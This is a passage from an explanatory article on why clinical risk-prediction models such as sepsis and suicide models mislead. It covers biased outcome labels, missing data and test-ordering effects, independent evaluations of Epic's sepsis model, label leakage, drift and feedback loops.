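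*Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* (2025), a study by researchers at Siemens Healthineers and Duke University, found that only 52% of the 10,175 emergency admissions that met the Sepsis-3 definition also met the Adult Sepsis Event definition. The rest more often had chronic kidney or liver disease, clotting disorders or bleeding. The researchers assumed that patients had normal organ function beforehand unless the data showed otherwise, so long-standing kidney disease could look like new organ failure. A model trained on such labels learns to raise sepsis alerts for chronic illness.

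The researchers got better results by combining the two definitions. But under each definition they excluded more than 11,000 patients whose sepsis status was unclear, and a hospital using the model on live patients cannot do that.

Billing codes bring a different bias. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction* describes a 2025 model whose developers labelled patients by their diagnosis codes because they preferred certainty to completeness. A medical expert then reviewed the cases the codes flagged. Such a review can remove patients wrongly coded as having sepsis, but it can't add those whose sepsis nobody coded.

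A label can also identify the right patients but place the event at the wrong time for the treatment decision. For *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). An alert 3.4 hours before formal onset, the median in the Massachusetts test, would therefore come more than three hours after they wanted to start treatment. The comparison is rough because the patients differed and the survey included only sepsis cases. The survey therefore can't show how many patients without sepsis these clinicians would have treated.

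*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,766 hospital stays with sepsis at the University of Michigan. In 84.8% of them, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

Because Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event both depend on what clinicians order, they can also miss the patients who most need an alert. If clinicians don't suspect infection in a septic patient, they don't order cultures or antibiotics, and the patient is labeled negative. An alert that correctly identified this patient would count as a false positive.

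### Labels that are worse for some groups

In the best-known case of an unequal label, the data were accurate. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest need, but its developers trained it to predict health care costs. Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Better cost records would not have solved the problem, because the software would still have predicted cost instead of need.

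With suicide, the inequality can arise when an official decides the cause of death. Rockett, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification*, studied 105,946 US deaths from 2003 to 2005 that officials had recorded either as suicide or as injury of undetermined intent. Among Black people, there were about 33 undetermined deaths for every 100 recorded suicides, compared with about 14 among white people. After adjustment for age, sex, education, method and any psychiatric condition on the death certificate, the odds of a death being recorded as undetermined were 2.4 times as high for Black people as for white people.

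Officials look for a note or a psychiatric history before they call a death a suicide. In a preliminary analysis by Rockett and colleagues, 31% of white people who died by suicide had left a note, compared with 18% of Black people. People with less access to mental health care are also less likely to have a psychiatric record. The study's main weakness is that nobody knows how many of the deaths classified as undetermined were suicides, and the proportion may differ by race.

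Rahman, Mozer and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language processing to improve suicide classification requires consideration of race*, used written case reports from 37 states to try to identify suicides among undetermined deaths. They also found excess misclassification of Black suicides and suggested that training on race-specific data might reduce it. However, their software learned from known suicides and known homicides, so it may not be good at telling a suicide from an accidental overdose. Rahman also told Scientific American that medical examiners consistently record less information about Black people's deaths.

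These faults may partly explain why one suicide model was least accurate for Black patients, American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and patients with no recorded race, as Psychiatric News (2021) reported. The researchers listed misclassified deaths as a possible cause, along with barriers to care and bias in diagnosis. The size of the gap is uncertain because they had to measure accuracy against the same death records.

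### What a reviewer can notice

A reviewer who opens a patient's chart can catch a labeling error if it causes a false alert and the chart shows why the alert is false. For example, a nurse may see that abnormal kidney results go back years, that the patient is already receiving antibiotics, or that a code for a suicide attempt refers to a past attempt.

Faults that lower a score are much harder to notice, because a patient whose risk the model underestimates may never trigger an alert. Obermeyer and colleagues used a separate measure of illness to compare many patients with equal scores, and found that Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. A nurse working through charts one at a time could not easily discover this.

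Follow-up can also mislead a reviewer. If a counsellor dismisses a suicide risk alert and the person later dies of an overdose that a coroner rules accidental, the service will record the dismissal as correct, even if the death was a suicide.

Trained reviewers can also disagree about the label after reading the same chart. In *Variability in Determining Sepsis Time Zero and Bundle Compliance Rates* (2018), Rhee, Brown and colleagues had three trained reviewers apply the SEP-1 rules to each of 80 sepsis cases. The three reviewers' start times for sepsis were within a minute of each other in only 29 cases, and within three hours in 54.

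An institution therefore has to check for errors in its outcome labels separately from reviewing alerts. It can have clinicians read a random sample of charts that triggered no alert and link its patients to death records. To find labels that are less accurate for some groups than others, it needs a second measure of the outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues had, and must compare that measure across groups at the same risk score.

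## Missing patient data

Models also make mistakes because of gaps in their input data, such as missing vital signs, blood tests or questionnaire answers. For example, a patient's record may have no result for lactate, a blood test that helps detect sepsis, because the doctor saw no need for the test, the laboratory lost the sample, or nobody noticed the patient getting worse. The record looks the same in each case, but the patient's risk is very different.

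### Why values are missing

Statisticians sort missing data into three kinds by what makes a value more likely to be missing. The clinical examples below come from *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025) and *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025).

- Data are missing completely at random if the gap has nothing to do with the patient. For example, a device fails, or a laboratory technician forgets to enter a result.
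- Data are missing at random, a confusing name, if the chance of a gap depends only on other information in the record. Staff may record the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, more often in intensive care than on other wards. The record shows which ward the patient was on, so a model can allow for the difference.
- Data are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on something the record lacks, often the missing value itself. A patient in severe pain may decline to rate it, and a clinician may skip a lactate test because she expects a normal result.

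The missing pain rating and the missing lactate test are both examples of informative missingness, in which a gap in the data is related to the patient's condition or care. The missing pain rating suggests a sicker patient, and the missing lactate test a healthier one. The record alone isn't enough to tell which kind of gap it contains. Someone would have to test the untested patients to learn whether their lactate levels were normal. Digitale and colleagues think hospital data are probably missing not at random, because staff measure more often when they expect an abnormal value.

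### What a test order reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information a test order carries, apart from the result. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, having had the test predicted whether a patient was alive three years later, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Having had the test was associated with lower survival for 211 of these tests and higher survival for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

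The researchers then compared each test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind) as predictors. For 174 tests, timing or results improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them.

Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. Doctors seldom test people in the middle of the night unless they are already ill, so the time of a test reflects the doctors' concern as well as the hospital's routines.

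The data are old, and each of these models used only one kind of test. Timing would probably add less to a model that already had dozens of other inputs. Still, a model trained on hospital records can learn to predict partly from clinicians' own suspicions. If an alert fires largely because a doctor ordered a lactate test, a nurse who treats the alert and the doctor's concern as separate warnings is counting the same evidence twice.

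Leaving out patients with incomplete records doesn't solve the problem, because sick patients have more data and developers would then train the model mostly on them. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of the standard anaesthetic risk rating, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1.

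### How live systems handle a gap

The simplest policy is to give no score unless every input is present. This avoids guesswork but can exclude almost every patient. In *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model*, Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues (2024) tried to calculate a standard five-item score for leukaemia patients from live hospital records in Denmark, but had enough data for only 7 of 1,099. A patient without a score can't trigger an alert, so every event in that group becomes a false negative. Staff may also mistake a blank score for a low one.

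A system can assume that a missing value is normal. Sun, Engelhard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* that this works only if clinicians skipped the test because the result would have been normal. If they skipped it because they overlooked the patient's decline, the assumption lowers the risk score of someone who needs an alert.

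Imputation means filling the gap with an estimate, which can come from several places:

- The average of other patients' results is easy to use. But if clinicians mostly test people they are worried about, the average will be too abnormal for a typical untested patient, and the system will raise more false alerts.
- The patient's own last result is often a better guide. It fails when the patient's condition changes quickly, which is when an alert matters most.
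- A statistical model can estimate the value from the rest of the record. Multiple imputation makes several plausible estimates and combines the results. These methods usually assume that an untested patient resembles tested patients with similar records, and informative missingness breaks that assumption.

Finally, developers can add a missing indicator, an extra input that records whether a value is absent. The model can then learn that untested patients have a higher or lower risk, but its predictions then depend partly on the habits of the staff who order the tests.

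None of these methods has consistently performed best in comparisons. Sun and colleagues used data from 105,198 hospital stays at Duke University Hospital to predict rapid deterioration within 12 hours. Results for seven of the 12 laboratory tests were missing about 90% of the time. In models that treated each 12-hour period separately, reusing the last result, or assuming a normal value if there was none, worked best. In a neural network that followed patients over time, marking the value as unknown worked better.

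Digitale and colleagues studied children on ventilators in intensive care, where staff take frequent measurements. Filling gaps with the last recorded value generally worked best. Their test may have slightly favoured that method because they first built a complete dataset by filling real gaps with values between neighbouring measurements, though more than four fifths of the original data were present.

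Gao and colleagues compared ways of handling missing data when predicting bloodstream infections in patients with central venous catheters at a Belgian hospital. Adding missing indicators, which are variables that record whether a value is missing, gave the highest AUC, up to 0.782. Filling in the median or most common value gave 0.776, and estimating missing values by regression gave 0.768. These small differences matter less than how each method fails when hospital practice changes.

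### When testing habits change

Suppose staff order a test for the 20% of patients who worry them most. Of these patients, 10% have the event, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall event rate is:

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

A model that relies only on whether staff ordered the test correctly predicts a risk of 10% for tested patients and 1% for everyone else. The table shows what happens among 100,000 patients, with the alert threshold at 5%, if the hospital makes the test routine or staff shortages stop it altogether.

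| | Test for the most worrying 20% | Test for everyone | Test for nobody |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predicted risk | 10% or 1% | 10% | 1% |
| True average risk | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Alerts | 20,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| PPV | 10% | 2.8% | none |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 100% | 0% |

The patients are equally ill in all three columns. When everyone is tested, the model predicts more than three times the true average risk and flags every patient. When nobody is tested, it predicts about a third of the true average risk and flags no one. In both cases the AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.5, because every patient gets the same score. A real model would have other inputs, so its errors would be smaller, but they would tend to go in the same directions.

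Gao and colleagues found that doctors at the Belgian hospital rarely ordered ciclosporin, a drug used as one of their model's inputs, after 2017. They also warn about changes in paperwork. If nurses only make a note when something is wrong, an empty field suggests that nothing was wrong. Once managers require a tick for every routine check, an empty field no longer suggests this. An alert system can also change which data are recorded if staff respond to alerts by ordering more tests.

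Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, call this kind of change "missingness shift". They argue that developers should first decide whether to predict a patient's risk from the recorded values alone or to also take into account which values are missing. In the worked example, a model that ignored test orders would predict 2.8% for everyone. That prediction would stay correct on average through both changes, but it could not identify which patients were at higher risk. Using the pattern of missing values makes predictions more accurate as long as the pattern's relationship to risk stays the same.

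Some patterns in missing data should be more stable than others. Catoire and colleagues give the example of a patient with a severe brain injury who can't tell staff whether she takes blood thinners. Her injury causes the gap, so it is likely to remain a warning sign in any hospital. A gap caused by a local ordering policy may lose its meaning when the policy changes.

Missing data is also easy to misinterpret. In Catoire and colleagues' data on 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux, information about low blood oxygen was missing for 33% of the severely injured and 14% of the others, so a system that treated this gap as reassuring would have been wrong. The gap was larger among the severely injured even though Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may skip an oxygen reading when a trauma patient doesn't look badly hurt.

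The same data provide only weak evidence on which method is best. The researchers compared the methods by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened (lower is better). Fitting a separate model for each pattern of missing values scored 0.165, compared with 0.228 for multiple imputation. However, about 22% of the patients had severe injuries, so predicting a 22% risk for every patient would have scored 0.170. The best method barely improved on this, and multiple imputation did worse. The study also didn't measure what happens when the pattern of missing values changes.

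### Using the same method in testing and in use

A model's test results can be misleading if the testers and the live system fill in missing values differently. Multiple imputation often causes this mismatch. During development, researchers usually use the recorded outcome to help estimate missing values. A live system can't do this because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, give the example of QRISK, a widely used calculator of cardiovascular risk. Its developers used multiple imputation, but the working version fills a gap with an average or the most common value. Tsvetanova and colleagues tested combinations of methods in 600 simulated scenarios and on the records of 6,600 lung surgery patients. They recommend working backwards from how the model will run:

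- If the live system will score patients with gaps in their data, the team should handle gaps in the same way during development, testing and use.
- If staff must fill in every input before the system gives a score, the team should develop and test the model on complete data, or use multiple imputation that includes the outcome.

For a hospital buying a model, the study's most useful finding is that bias in the test results depended mainly on how the testers handled missing data, and much less on what the developers had done. If a hospital fills gaps carefully for its evaluation but then runs software that inserts averages, it has tested a different system from the one its staff will use. Silent testing avoids this if the software treats missing data exactly as it will after launch.

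The simulations were simple, with two inputs and gaps in only one. Part of the result is true by definition, because Tsvetanova and colleagues measured bias as the difference from performance under the live method. Their advice still addresses a common omission. Gao and colleagues cite a review of 16 earlier models for catheter infections. The review found no information about the amount or handling of missing data for 11 of the models, and no discussion of how to handle gaps in live use for any of them.

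### A leukaemia model without its key inputs

Even a consistent method may fail if the live records have gaps that were not in the research data. Agius and colleagues found this when they connected their leukaemia model to live records in Denmark. The model uses 84 variables to predict whether a patient newly diagnosed with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, usually a slow-growing blood cancer, will have a serious infection or need treatment within two years.

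Two of the software's three most important inputs are the Binet stage, a measure of how advanced the disease is, and the mutation status of the IGHV gene. In the research data, the stage was present for every patient and the IGHV status for 79%. In the live records, the stage was present for only 28% of patients and the IGHV status for 9%. Doctors had mostly written this information in the patients' notes, but the software could read only structured fields. People had typed it into such fields by hand for the research database.

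The model still produced a prediction for every patient. Among its high-confidence predictions, PPV fell from 72% in the original test, where all 145 patients had both markers, to 58% in the live records. Missing data explain only part of this fall. The event occurred in 39% of the original test group and 31% of the live group. With its original sensitivity and specificity, the model would have had a PPV of about 63% in the live group, so the lower base rate accounts for more than half of the drop. The live records also contained less than a year of laboratory results on average, compared with ten years in the research data.

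Missing markers had a clearer effect on the model's confidence. It rated 25% of all live predictions as high-confidence, compared with 83% of those for patients who had both markers, though few patients did. Agius and colleagues found that the overall amount of missing data made little difference to whether a prediction was correct. They attribute the weakness to key inputs such as the Binet stage, which was never missing during the model's development. The hospitals have since started entering both markers in structured fields.

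A doctor reviewing the case could often have corrected this problem by reading the stage in the notes, but the doctor would need to know that the software hadn't found it.

### Patients with thin records

Some patients have very little in their records. A model that counts past diagnoses or visits will get a count of zero for a healthy person who had no reason to come, an ill person who couldn't get an appointment, or a patient who went elsewhere. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, note that records from a single site can lack critical events because people use several health care institutions.

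Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, tested two existing models on data from 16,835 adult patients of an Indian Health Service facility in the US Southwest. The Vanderbilt model, which relies heavily on counts of billing and administrative codes, had an AUC of 0.68 for suicide attempts within 90 days, hardly better than the 0.66 of the facility's existing screening. The other model, from the Mental Health Research Network, a group of US health systems, had an AUC of 0.81.

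Two of the ten strongest predictors in the network's model use patients' answers to a question about suicidal thoughts, but the researchers didn't have answers to individual questions from this facility. The model still ranked patients well using its other inputs, such as diagnoses of depression and drug use disorder. Its predicted percentages, like the Vanderbilt model's, were inaccurate until the researchers adjusted them to the local population.

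Haroz and colleagues suspect that the Vanderbilt model did worse because code counts vary with how each clinic works and records its visits. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how complete the records were, so the study can't show that incomplete records caused the errors.

A model that scores patients only when they visit cannot give a timely alert for those who have not visited recently. Of 388 suicide attempts, 280 followed a recent visit at which staff could have intervened. The same was true of only 18 of 36 suicide deaths. No improvement in the model could have produced a timely alert at a visit for the other 108 attempts and 18 deaths. Human review is also harder when the patient's record contains little information. The reviewer may need to speak to the patient, or ask another clinic for its records, before dismissing an alert.

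### Silence from phones and wearables

Some mental health programmes monitor people between appointments with phone questionnaires or wearable devices that record sleep and movement. The data stop when someone takes off the device, lets the battery run out or ignores the questions. If people do this more often when they are unwell, more data will be missing during the periods that the monitoring is meant to detect.

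There is some evidence that patients' symptoms affect how much data they provide. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, a systematic review, describes earlier work by its authors in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder were more likely to charge their devices and answer questions when their symptoms were minimal. The review also hypothesizes that people may stop wearing a device during depression because of fatigue or social withdrawal, and that erratic use might indicate mania. Few of the studies in the review modelled missing data explicitly.

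If a monitoring system fills gaps with the last reading, a patient who stops sending data will appear unchanged even if they are getting worse. Treating every gap as an emergency would raise many false alerts, since healthy people also forget to charge their watches. Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how much missing data might raise the risk of relapse. Suppose a device sends no data on 30% of days before a relapse and on 10% of other days. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a day without data would raise a 1% risk of relapse to about 3%. With these invented figures, missing data might justify a friendly phone call but nothing more intrusive.

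### What reviewers need to know about missing data

The Danish leukaemia system shows doctors a confidence rating with each prediction, as well as the factors that most affected that patient's score. High-confidence predictions in the live records were more accurate, scoring 0.50 compared with 0.29 for all predictions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement between predictions and outcomes. Agius and colleagues did not measure whether doctors made better decisions when they saw the rating.

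A confidence rating only signals that a reviewer should be careful, so an alert should also list the important inputs that are missing or out of date and show what the system used in their place. For example, it could show that a patient has had no lactate test for 14 hours, that the system reused yesterday's normal result, and that the predicted risk would rise from 6% to 15% if the lactate were now high. The nurse would then know that a new blood test could change the decision. If the missing item is a diagnosis or disease stage, the reviewer can look for it in the notes.

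The alert should show when a test order, rather than its result, has raised the score. Otherwise the reviewer may mistake a colleague's suspicion for new evidence.

Reviewing alerts does not help patients whose missing data prevented an alert. For these patients, the system should display "not scored" instead of a low number or a blank. Someone also needs to regularly check a list of patients whom the system could not score or whose devices have stopped sending data.

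## Choices made when a model is put into use

Two hospitals can get very different results from the same model, depending on which patients they monitor, where they set the threshold and when the alerts arrive. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a US company, builds into its hospital record software. Epic released the first version in 2018 and the second in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

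### One model in different hospitals

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent test, covering 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They found an AUC of 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's threshold, a score of 6 out of 100, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. The PPV was 12%, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

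The alerts also added little to what clinicians were already doing. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 (7%) triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, 60% received timely antibiotics anyway.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that Michigan's low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to flag as many potential cases as possible. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would then have missed more than 67% of sepsis cases. Raising the threshold could not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

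Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes and dated sepsis from when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The different definitions may explain part of the gap, but Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled data on 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, with far more variation between sites than chance would produce.

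Those results are for the first version. For the second, Epic switched to a more flexible type of model that each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each retrained it. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
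|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version outperformed the first at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. One hospital also cannot copy another's threshold. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases at Emory's threshold of 37. Emory would catch more cases at Michigan's threshold of 14, but it would also raise more false alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

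Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. The results of a silent test by Dutta and colleagues in Massachusetts fit this explanation. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care is very ill, which makes patients harder to rank by risk.

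A model can have a high overall AUC because many patients in the test are easy to distinguish from those with sepsis. In the Massachusetts test, 68% of visits were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. For this group, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity would flag 36% of patients, with a PPV of 19.5%. A hospital that plans to use the model on its wards needs results from ward patients.

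Hospitals also differ in how quickly they collect the data the model needs. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they were counted as missed, Michigan's sensitivity would fall from 60% to about 42%, although clinicians may recognise many of them without an alert.

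### When the alert arrives

A sepsis alert is of little use if staff are already treating the patient for sepsis. Kamran and colleagues tested the first version at Michigan on 77,582 hospital stays, using three cut-off times for the scores they counted. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the first sign of treatment.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
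|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Throughout the stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians began to act, the model ranked patients no better than chance, partly because its inputs include clinicians' own decisions. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 2 p.m. and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The antibiotics raise the patient's score above the alert threshold at 2.20 p.m. At 5 p.m. the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation counts the alert as correct, with more than two and a half hours' warning, even though it only reflected the doctor's suspicion.

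Researchers call this problem label leakage. The AUC fell to 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before a blood culture order, but only to 0.61 when they counted only scores from before an order for fluids. This difference supports label leakage as an explanation, because doctors may order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because early predictions are harder even without it. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that left out clinicians' orders and used mainly vital signs, nursing scores and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. This suggests that much of the fall in Epic's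 model came from having less information, and the rest from its use of data that reflect clinicians' decisions.

Alerts from the first version also came late in two county emergency departments in Houston, Texas. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits and found a median warning time of 0 minutes. In half of the 2,253 visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun.

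Ostermayer and colleagues found that the model had a sensitivity of about 42% and a PPV of 31% over the whole hospital visit, with late alerts included. When they counted only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert, sensitivity fell to 15% and PPV to 8%. Some of the delay may have come from how the hospitals displayed alerts, because staff saw an alert only when they opened the patient's chart.

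The second version appears to give more useful warnings. Wong and colleagues repeated their test using only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For correctly flagged patients, the median warning came from 1.4 hours (at Emory) to 7.1 hours (at Michigan) before clinicians acted.

Dutta and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy under the Sepsis-3 definition when they excluded scores generated after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. When they excluded scores generated after the first lactate order, however, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so the second version may still depend partly on clinicians' suspicions. The evidence is ambiguous, because the same restriction raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests it also changed which patients the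 researchers were comparing.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

Sepsis software recalculates each patient's score about every 15 minutes, so a patient may cross the threshold many times. An evaluation can count each patient once or check every prediction separately. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both for the second version, using 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per prediction. The PPV was 14.5% per stay, or about six false alerts for each true one, and about 4% per prediction, or about 24 false alerts for each true one.

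An invented example shows how one model can have two PPVs. Of 1,000 patients, 40 develop sepsis. The model flags 25 of these 40, and 150 of the other 960. It checks every patient once an hour, and an alert counts as true only if sepsis begins within the next eight hours. Each of the 25 flagged patients with sepsis triggers ten alerts before it begins, three of them in the last eight hours. Each of the 150 flagged patients without sepsis triggers 11 alerts.

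| | Counting patients | Counting alerts |
|---|---:|---:|
| True | 25 | 75 |
| False | 150 | 1,825 |
| PPV | 14% | 4% |

The AUC changes because the two methods compare different scores. For the analysis per stay, Tuttle and colleagues took each sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. Ward staff could not choose scores this way, because they don't know in advance when sepsis will begin. The method also leaves out false alerts from earlier in the sepsis patients' stays.

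The analysis per prediction tested, at each hour, whether recent scores separated the patients who would develop sepsis within eight hours from everyone else still in hospital. This is a harder task because half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, and those who stayed longer were probably sicker and harder to tell apart from those developing sepsis.

Other studies of the second version found a smaller drop in AUC. The AUC per prediction was 0.84 in the Massachusetts test and between 0.75 and 0.86 in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Those hospitals had retrained the model on their own patients, whereas the Boston hospitals used Epic's general version. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. This method may have lowered the AUC, because it doesn't reflect the model's tendency to give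 higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common. The low PPV is more consistent across studies. Wong and colleagues found that only 2% to 4% of predictions above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours.

The relevant figure depends on what staff do after an alert. If a hospital adds a patient to a watch list after the first alert, the PPV per stay is a reasonable guide to the workload. If a nurse must reassess the patient after every alert, the PPV per alert is more relevant. Healthcare Innovation reported that, with the first version at Michigan, staff who reassessed patients at every alert would have needed 109 evaluations to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours.

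Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by muting them for several hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this, though they note that it cannot make the alerts more accurate. An early false alert can also silence a later one that would have come just before sepsis began. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53. The harm may be smaller in practice if staff watch the patient closely after the first alert, but if they dismiss it, muting removes the next warning.

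### Drift

Drift is a change in a model's performance after launch because patients, treatments or record-keeping have changed. It can happen when staff order different tests or a new disease appears. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a sharp rise in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling planned operations. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* puts the increase at 43%.

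The model may still have ranked patients as well as before. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which it performed about equally well for patients with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. A hospital that monitored only the AUC could therefore have overlooked a large increase in its nurses' workload. Hospitals also need to track the number of alerts and the share that are true.

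Dutta and colleagues checked the second version's performance every week and found no drift. Their test lasted less than six months, however, and nobody was acting on the alerts.

### When a successful alert looks false

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a model's alerts prevent the events it predicts, those alerts count as false positives, so the model's success makes it look less accurate.

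Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. If nobody acts, 20 of the flagged patients and nine of the other 900 have the event. The table shows how well the model would appear to perform, depending on the effect of the staff's response. The AUC here is calculated only from whether each patient was flagged.

| Response to the alert | Events among flagged patients | PPV | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
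| Nobody acts | 20 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Staff prevent half the events | 10 | 10% | 0.72 |
| Staff act, with no effect | 20 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Staff cause ten extra events | 30 | 30% | 0.85 |

The model appears least accurate when its alerts help patients and most accurate when they lead to harm. If the hospital then retrains the model on records from the second row, the new version will give similar patients a risk of 10%, which is too low to trigger an alert at a threshold of 15%. Staff will stop treating them early, and the ten prevented events will return.

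van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. In their main example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer. It uses a model to predict who will live longest, and treats only those patients. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people it would help most. They die sooner than before, and the model's AUC rises.

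They also work out what a change in AUC means when staff start treating high-risk patients who previously went untreated. As in the table, a fall in AUC means the treatment helped, and a rise means it did harm. If a model had selected the patients for the online skills training in Simon's trial, the extra self-harm could have made the model look more accurate.

Calibration can mislead in the same way. In the table, the predicted risk of 20% remains correct only if the staff's response has no effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is well calibrated both before and after launch, either it did not change anyone's treatment or the changes made no difference to outcomes.

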